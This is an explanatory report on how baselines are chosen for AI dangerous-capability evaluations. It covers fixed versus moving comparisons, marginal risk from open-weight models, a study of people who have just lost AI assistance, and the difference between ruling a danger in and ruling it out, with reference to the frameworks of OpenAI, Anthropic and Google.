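OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises the company's compliance with the Code, shows how OpenAI filled in the last row. Its second tier for these weapons repeats the 2021 baseline, but its first tier covers models with little advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date for that comparison. A model that adds little to what is public today but a great deal to what was public in 2021 could therefore fit both tiers.

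None of the developers' weapons thresholds includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon, or all of them.

The thresholds for AI research are more precise. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. OpenAI compares its researchers' productivity with 2024 levels. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so this wording may soon change.

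### Small steps and a large total

In an invented example, novices attempt a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. They succeed 5% of the time with pre-AI tools, 10% with last year's model and 14% with this year's.

| Tools | Success rate | Compared with the previous row | Compared with pre-AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI tools | 5% | | |
| Last year's model | 10% | +5 points (2 times) | +5 points (2 times) |
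| This year's model | 14% | +4 points (1.4 times) | +9 points (2.8 times) |

Suppose the developer adds safeguards whenever a model raises the success rate by more than 5 points. If it compares each model with the one before, neither release triggers the rule. Five more releases that each added 4 points would take the success rate to 34% without triggering it. If the developer instead compares each model with pre-AI tools, this year's model triggers the rule.

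Smaller differences are also harder to detect. A trial with 160 people per group has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 14%, but only about a 20% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%. Detecting the smaller rise reliably would take more than 1,000 people per group. A developer that compares its new model with its old one in a trial of ordinary size will therefore usually find "no significant uplift", even if the models together have nearly tripled the original rate.

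The main argument for a fixed baseline is that it records this accumulated risk. A moving baseline isolates what a release adds, which is what a developer controls when deciding whether to release a model. If last year's model is available and nobody can withdraw it, holding back this year's model prevents only the last 4 points. Unlike a comparison with 2021, comparing models with each other also shows what AI can do now that it couldn't do before. Ellison and colleagues organised their analysis of biology benchmarks around that question.

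A fixed baseline becomes less informative once models are well past the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so the label doesn't show which is the most dangerous or by how much.

### When other models are already available

Developers use both kinds of baseline. They compare a model with a fixed baseline to decide whether it is dangerous, then consider other companies' models when deciding how much protection it needs. Google, for instance, reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

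Anthropic says it considers competitors because the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe, if one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue without strong protections. But its policy also requires it to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

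OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It has to rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom but only slows it, because standards can still fall a long way if every company stays slightly above the least careful one.

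The argument about marginal risk matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The European Commission's chapter exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available to download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. By the same reasoning, a second open-weight model adds little danger if it is no more capable than the first.

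The reasoning fails if the comparison uses a closed model, which people can use only through its developer. Suppose both models in the invented example are closed, and their safeguards hold attackers to a 6% success rate. Another company then releases an open-weight model that allows 10% once attackers remove its safeguards. The release looks harmless next to a closed model that would allow 14% without safeguards, but it raises attackers' success rate from 6% to 10%. The right comparison is with what attackers can already use, rather than with the most capable model.

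Marginal risk can also leave nobody responsible. If two companies release equally capable open-weight models in the same week, each can truthfully claim that its release added nothing given the other's, although together they raised attackers' chances of success. A limit on total risk, measured against a fixed baseline, avoids this problem. Marginal risk is still useful for choosing precautions. Once open-weight models have pushed total risk past the limit, one company's safeguards can't bring it back down, and controls on laboratory supplies might reduce it more.

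### People who have just lost their AI

To measure a pre-AI baseline today, researchers need people who work as they would have before AI, and taking AI away from them may not be enough. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested this with 1,222 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The group that had lost GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the group that had never had it solved 74% (73% on the study's web page) and skipped 11%.

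This first result probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group. If the groups were alike at the start, about 44 of the 185 people left in the AI group would have been excluded without the AI's help. If those 44 solved 10% of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group would have averaged 59%, close to its real score, even if AI did no harm.

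The second experiment fixed this by testing people's skill before anyone had AI. The gap shrank, with people who had lost the AI scoring 71% and the control group 77%. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension, the scores were 76% and 89%.

People's later scores also varied with how they had used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Those who reported not using it solved 89%, well above the control group, which suggests that they were better or more motivated to begin with.

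People who use AI all day may do worse than usual in their first session without it, so recruiting them for an unaided group could lower the human baseline. If the human score falls from 77% to 71%, an AI that scores 80% leads by 9 points instead of 3. Measured uplift also rises by 6 points, though the AI hasn't changed.

Trials in which the same people work both with and without AI could have a similar bias. If half of the unaided tasks come straight after a task with AI, and scores on those tasks fall by 6 points, the trial overstates uplift by 3 points. Balancing the task order doesn't remove this error. Researchers could leave a few days between the two conditions, or check whether the result holds when they compare only each person's first task.

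People who never use AI are increasingly unusual, so recruiting only them would create a selection effect. Heavy users may decline to take part, like the developers who refused to work without AI. It is better to recruit typical members of the population, record how much they use AI, let them practise without it, and pay them for correct answers, which Liu and colleagues did not do. The practice matters most for a comparison with 2021. If evaluators want to know how today's workers would manage without AI, they shouldn't correct for being out of practice, because that is part of the answer.

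The experiments don't show that AI erodes skill in the long run. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. The control group had also just practised alone on the earlier problems, so some of the gap may be practice the AI group missed rather than ability it lost. It would take a much longer study to learn how years of AI use affect an experienced professional.

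### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

To rule a danger in, an evaluator has to show that a model gives enough help to be worrying, but ruling it out requires showing that the model can't give that much help to any attacker of concern by any likely route. A failed attempt doesn't show this, because a better prompt or a more practised user might have succeeded. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do.

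OpenAI notes that a low score on some evaluations can help show that a model hasn't reached a risk threshold, but that a passing score doesn't establish that it has. A virology quiz is a plausible example, since a model that fails it is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work.

A trial can also find statistically significant uplift without showing whether it reaches a dangerous level. Suppose a developer considers an uplift of 10 points dangerous, and a trial with 100 people per group finds success rates of 5% without AI and 14% with it. The uplift is 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 17. Because the interval includes 10 points, the trial neither shows that the uplift is dangerous nor rules it out. The whole interval would have to lie above 10 points to show danger, or below to rule it out.

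Ruling a danger in and ruling it out call for different baselines because different mistakes matter. An evaluator who wants to rule a danger in should give the control group good ordinary tools, enough time and a reason to try hard. Otherwise, a critic can reply that the AI only did what a search engine would have done. An evaluator who wants to rule a danger out should make uplift as easy to find as is realistic, by limiting the control group to pre-AI tools and giving the AI group trained users and no safeguards. If uplift is still small, the conclusion that the danger is absent is much more convincing.

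The same applies to comparisons with experts. To show that an AI is better than experts, evaluators have to compare it with well-paid specialists who can use their usual reference works. But if an AI scores below even tired, poorly paid experts, it is very probably below expert level on that test.

Comparing a new model with last year's can rule out only added danger. The comparison is reassuring about the total danger if earlier evidence showed that last year's model was acceptably safe, but even then the uncertainties in the two results add up. If last year's model gave at most 8 points of uplift and this year's adds at most 7, the total could be as high as 15.

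OpenAI's statements about its model Astra show the difference between failing to rule out a dangerous capability and confirming it. OpenAI first announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", which meant only that its evidence was no longer reassuring. After further tests, *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model does meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI has also treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. This caution is sensible where a mistake could be disastrous, but it means that a "High" label isn't always proof that a model has the capability.

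### Which evidence bears on which threat

| Threat | Most direct evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a known weapon | Novices with AI against novices with pre-AI tools | Steps the trial leaves out |
| A skilled team designs a new weapon | Teams with AI against leading specialists | Too few specialists to test |
| An AI attacks computers by itself | AI alone against well-defended systems | Whether attackers can get past its safeguards |

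For known weapons, a novice trial is the closest match to the thresholds if its participants fit the thresholds' definition of a novice. OpenAI and Anthropic both assume that novices have a basic technical background. The undergraduates in the laboratory trial are closer to this than the ten non-scientists in the computer-based biology trial, who would not qualify. An expert baseline is only a rough guide to how good the AI's advice is.

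For new weapons, Anthropic considers a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, whose main obstacle is access to one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. Beating ordinary virologists on a test would not show that an AI can replace such a specialist. The ideal trial would compare teams that have the AI with teams that have a specialist, but recruiting enough specialists would be nearly impossible. Evaluators will therefore have to test parts of the work and rely on judgment for the rest. An Anthropic threshold from March 2025 concerned state programmes with moderate resources, which would have required another comparison group.

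For an AI that acts alone, the main question is whether it can carry out the attack at all. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity concerns a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Whether a model meets this threshold doesn't depend on how a human expert would score. Human results still help show how well protected the systems were and what the attack would have cost without AI. RAND's follow-up showed that an AI acting alone may succeed even where novices using a chatbot fail.
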